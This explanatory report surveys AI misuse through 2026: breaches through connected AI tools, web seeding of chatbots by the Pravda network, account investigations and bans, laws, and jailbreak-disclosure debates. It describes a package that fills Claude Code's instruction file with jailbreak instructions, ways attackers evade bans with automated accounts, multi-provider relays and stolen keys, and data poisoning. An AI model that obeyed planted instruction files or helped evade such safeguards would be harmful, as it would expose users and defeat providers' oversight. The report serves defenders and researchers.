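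Some thefts happen through an AI tool that nobody has altered. In April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began when an employee connected a work account to Context.ai, an AI productivity tool, and granted it full permissions. Attackers who had broken into Context.ai used that connection to enter Vercel's internal systems. Sophos also describes thieves using access tokens from Drift, a chatbot, to get into several companies' Salesforce customer databases. Even a thorough check of such a tool's model and code could miss this risk, which comes from the access a company gives the tool.

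The same kind of tampering can also be a jailbreak. Claude Code reads an instruction file in each project's folder, which programmers normally use to describe the project and its coding rules. Check Point Research found a package on criminal forums that fills this file with instructions to ignore safety rules. People install it to jailbreak their own copy of Claude Code. If an attacker put such a file in a project that other people download, they could become the victims.

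### Seeding the web with false pages

Attackers can also try to influence a chatbot through text on the open web. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that it was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year, even though the sites had few human readers. The group suggested that the articles were partly intended for AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming". It inferred this from how the sites behave, since their operators have not explained their purpose.

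A chatbot can repeat false claims from web pages either because its developer trained it on those pages or because it found them while searching the web for an answer. Outsiders often can't tell which happened, although a link to one of the pages suggests a search.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no information in 18%. In 56 answers (12%), they linked to the network's pages.

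*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. In tests of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to note that a claim was disputed. These references mostly appeared when a question closely matched one of the network's stories. The researchers think the main problem is "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published very little, so a search turns up mostly propaganda.

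The two studies differ mainly in their prompts. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it, which makes a false answer more likely. Its 33% figure is a reasonable measure of how chatbots respond to such prompts, but a poor estimate of how often ordinary users see false answers. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The academic study was small, and different questions could have changed its results.

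In a third study, published in October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, including official media, which is a broader category than the other two studies counted. The rate was just over 10% for neutral questions and about a quarter for malicious ones, which supports the view that wording explains much of the disagreement between the studies. All three studies tested chatbots from 2025, so their rates may not apply to current models.

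Even if the Pravda network does influence chatbots, it is not a backdoor, because the false claims are public and anyone who asks about the subject may get them without using a secret trigger. If a chatbot finds the pages through a search, its parameters haven't changed, and the developer can fix the problem by excluding the sites. In that case the chatbot is relying on a bad source, which isn't prompt injection unless the pages contain instructions for the model. If the pages enter the training data and change what a model states as fact, that is data poisoning, and excluding the sites from searches won't undo it.

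Laboratory experiments with poisoned documents suggest that someone could try to plant a real backdoor through the same kind of website, but nobody has publicly shown that the Pravda network has done so.

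## What have companies, courts and governments done?

Most of the attackers investigators have caught were using a company-hosted model, so the company had a chance to notice. Its investigators can review an account's whole history, which is how they catch people whose individual requests look harmless.

### Investigating accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a customer was having Claude rewrite news articles, as many publishers do. But across the whole account, the customer was turning the same stories into opposite political versions for different audiences. Investigators traced the articles to a French advertising agency and about 70 fake news websites, which had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic removed the account before the network had reached many real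 readers.

After an investigation, companies usually ban the accounts and use the evidence to improve their safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports doing both after catching government-backed groups using Gemini. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

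Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 banned attackers and reports that the most dangerous were easier to recognise by the software they had built around the model than by how many attack techniques they used or whether they used a chat window, the API or Claude Code. This software linked the stages of an attack with little human input. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

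Companies also share indicators, the technical traces that help others recognise an attacker, such as internet addresses and domain names. They receive tips from outside too. One from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Sharing findings can help even when the attacker used another developer's model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned a large-scale attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was confident that they had found the flaw with AI, though probably not with Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

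Indicators go out of date, and AI can speed this up. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until none did. A list of known malicious files would do little against that group.

A ban also removes only the part of an operation that depends on the account. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The employees could have continued that research without ChatGPT.

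None of these reports shows what share of misuse the companies catch. Anthropic says its September cases aren't typical and that it chose them because they were notable or new.

### How attackers get around a ban

The simplest response to a ban is to open another account, and attackers have automated this. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one China-linked group try to use a program that registers premium accounts, gets past the phone check and immediately cancels the subscription. Another group pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single relay. Losing one account then does little to disrupt the group, and each company sees only part of what the group is doing. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces these relays leave.

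Stolen access is a harder problem because the account belongs to a real customer. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month in spring 2026. The activist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The activist reached the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets.

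In another case, people linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says all the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems, not its own.

Demand for such access seems to be growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising a September report by Google, says underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Bans may have contributed to the increase by making accounts scarcer, but the price alone isn't enough to show whether they did.

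In August 2026, Anthropic warned some customers that malware had stolen their Claude login sessions. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a small file, called a session cookie, that keeps them logged in. Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* explains that a thief who copies this cookie looks like someone who has already logged in. Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, doesn't help because the thief never reaches the login page.

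The malware was a general type that copies passwords and cookies for many services. It infected mostly Windows computers and a few Macs. One affected user blamed a pirated game. According to the notice, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*, the thief used the sessions to "consume their usage", meaning the AI use that customers had paid for. The notice doesn't specify what the thief did with that usage.

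Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment methods and refunded unauthorised charges. It told them to remove the malware first, since a program still on the computer could steal the new session too. The next steps were to change the password of the e-mail account they used for Claude, turn on two-factor authentication for that account, and replace any passwords saved in their browsers.

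Attackers can also move to a company with weaker safeguards or use open-weight models, as the operator who attacked online retailers did for part of the campaign. OpenAI expects that advanced hacking capabilities won't stay within a few American companies for long. Bans still slow attackers down and cost them money, and may push them towards weaker models, but bans hinder attackers less as those models improve.

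### Wider access for verified defenders

Companies have also tried to make safeguards less of a burden on legitimate security work. In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme that gives people more access if they verify their identity. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company also committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work.

In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the model OpenAI released for them, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. The model can also help analysts examine compiled software without its source code, which is useful for studying malware. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presents this as a shift from limiting what models do to checking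 who uses them.

Anthropic has been more selective with its strongest models. Through Project Glasswing, it lets chosen organisations use them to secure important software. In June 2026, it was expanding the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. A smaller group is easier to supervise, but small companies and independent researchers are less likely to get in.

An identity check establishes who someone is but can't show what they intend. One ShinyHunters associate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the associate had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker had a genuine record as a security researcher. Verification works better when the company keeps monitoring approved users, because it can then connect any abuse to a real name.

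Criminals also try to steal access to restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal trying to reach an unreleased Claude model tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model and all of them failed.

### What the law punishes

Prosecutors can use existing fraud laws to charge someone who commits fraud with a chatbot. In the United States, federal wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Laws against breaking into computers also apply when the attacker uses AI.

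Prosecutions over the misuse of AI can fail, though. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The jury had to decide whether the calls met the definitions of those crimes, since nobody disputed that the voice was fake. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it.

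Making or selling a tool can be a crime even if the maker never attacks anyone. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers people who make or supply a program or data intending it to be used for hacking, or who supply it believing that this is likely. The Fraud Act has a similar offence for tools made for fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The United States has no equally broad offence, so prosecutors there usually have to show that a seller conspired in or assisted a buyer's crime, although selling stolen passwords can be a crime in itself.

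Japan also punishes people for making malware. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for creating malicious software with the help of several chatbots. He had no background in the computer industry, and police had not found any damage from the program.

Writing or sharing a jailbreak often breaches only the AI company's terms of service, and the usual penalty is losing the account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal hacking law merely by using their authorized access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling makes it hard to treat an ordinary customer's jailbreak as hacking. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 was different because it also alleged that the defendants used stolen keys.

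A jailbreak can still be part of a crime. Under the British offences, a tool can consist of data, which could include a prompt. Someone who sells a prompt on a criminal forum as a way to write ransomware runs a greater legal risk than someone who publishes the same words in a research paper. Courts have rarely had to decide when sharing a jailbreak is a crime, because the prosecutions reported so far have been for what people made or did with AI.

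### Sexual images and duties on developers

Lawmakers have moved fastest on sexual images of real people. In some countries, older laws already covered AI-made sexual abuse images of children. In October 2024, a British court jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI to make such images from photographs of real children. Laws on images of adults had more gaps.

| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
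|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones; requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | In force; the removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to | The offence has been in force since February 2026 |
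| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Creates offences aimed at "nudification" tools and at AI tools made for producing child abuse images | Passed; each offence applies only from its own start date |
| EU directive on violence against women (2024) | Requires member states to criminalise publishing fake sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm | Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply |
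| Amendment to the EU AI Act | Bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent | Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, with 2 December 2026 as the date for compliance |

The American act doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it, or a company that only sells the software. The British creation offence covers the person who makes the image, and the newer British and European rules apply to the software's supplier. Banning suppliers could prevent more harm than prosecuting individual users, since a single app can have many thousands of customers. But a ban can't remove copies of altered open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

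In April 2026, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what US prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Take It Down Act. Civil liberties groups object mainly to the 48-hour rule. They fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures without checking them, because leaving up an unlawful one is riskier. Victims' advocates answer that an image can spread widely in two days.

The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models against theft and tampering, which should make it harder to plant a backdoor. The act presumes that a model is in this class if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

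These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't exempt its developer from these duties.

The act sets no minimum score for resisting jailbreaks. Choosing one would be hard because the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it reported testing. Regulators can ask whether a developer looked for weaknesses and responded to them, but a developer that did both may still release a model that people can jailbreak.

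### Should researchers publish jailbreaks?

People who find a jailbreak can tell the developer, publish it, or do both in turn. The main argument for publishing is that outsiders can then check what companies and governments say. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, few outsiders had read the report behind the decision, and the public was left with conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was.

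Publication also puts pressure on developers who ignore private reports, and it gives smaller companies attacks to test their own models against. Keeping a method secret achieves little if criminals already have it. But people who could not have written a jailbreak prompt themselves can copy a published one in seconds, and it may work on models whose developers have had no warning.

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere published a program that automatically generated jailbreaks. Text it produced using open-weight models also worked on several companies' chatbots. The researchers had told the companies beforehand, and the companies could block the specific examples, but this didn't remove the underlying weakness. Publication gave attackers a method and showed developers that they needed to defend against more than known prompts.

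Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately, give the maker time to repair it, and then publish. This suits jailbreaks of closed models fairly well, because the developer can block them for everyone at once. The case for withholding a working prompt is stronger for open-weight models, which can't be repaired this way, especially if the model's answers could help someone build a weapon. Researchers can often describe the kind of attack and its success rate without publishing the prompt.

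In 2025, OpenAI offered a $25,000 bug bounty for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden questions about biology, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement keeps dangerous answers from spreading, but it also lets the company decide what the public learns. Bounties usually cover only the subjects the company has chosen, so they can supplement independent testing but not replace it.

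Researchers who test a model without an invitation have limited legal protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms.

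More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter that year asking AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and not to close their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a study by banning the researcher, without going to court. It is also hard to keep, because a researcher's account can look exactly like an attacker's to the company. Registering researchers in advance would help, as long as the company can't refuse those it expects to be critical.

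### What a targeted organisation can do

An organisation under attack often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, but most defences don't depend on knowing. Google found that intruders with AI agents still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The agents mainly let intruders work faster and at larger scale, and they leave traffic and code that defenders can detect.

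Multi-factor authentication stops many attackers who have only a password, but the August thefts show that it is not enough on its own. Organisations also need to keep malware off staff computers and to be able to end all of an account's open sessions quickly, because changing the password may not lock out a thief who is already logged in.

Installing patches quickly has become more urgent. Google found a server running a system that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out what the patch repaired, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. Attackers can therefore use a patch to find the flaw it repairs, which puts organisations that install it late at risk. Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. No patch exists for such a flaw when the attacks start,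 so organisations also need to limit what an intruder can reach from one computer.

AI produces many supposed exploits that don't work, so defenders have to choose which warnings to act on. They can sensibly start with internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to be using. On 13 November 2026, for example, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August.

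Payment fraud needs a different defence, since a fraudster with a cloned voice or face doesn't have to break into anything. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in its analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, advises companies to treat voice, video and e-mail as untrusted when someone asks for a payment, a change to a supplier's bank details or a new password. Staff should confirm the request by calling a number they already have, not one in the message, and a second person should approve large payments. The safety report cites research in which listeners mistook AI-generated voices for real speakers 80% of the time, so training staff to listen for oddities is a poor substitute for these checks.

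In the Arup case, a call to the London office on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the fake video was. Large companies in Britain also have a legal reason to review their procedures. Since September 2025, they can be criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud for the company's benefit and the company had no reasonable measures to prevent it. The offence covers such fraud when it is committed with AI-made documents, but it does not cover fraud against the company.

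Anthropic advises organisations that use AI to guard their AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems, and to buy access only from authorised sellers. One group that offered cheap access to Claude secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

Organisations should also record which files their agents open, which commands they run and which outside services they contact. Without such a log, an organisation may be unable to tell an employee's request from an instruction hidden in a web page. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should log agents' movements on their networks and set up decoy systems to trap attackers' agents. A decoy has no legitimate users, so any attempt to log in to it, by a person or a program, deserves attention.
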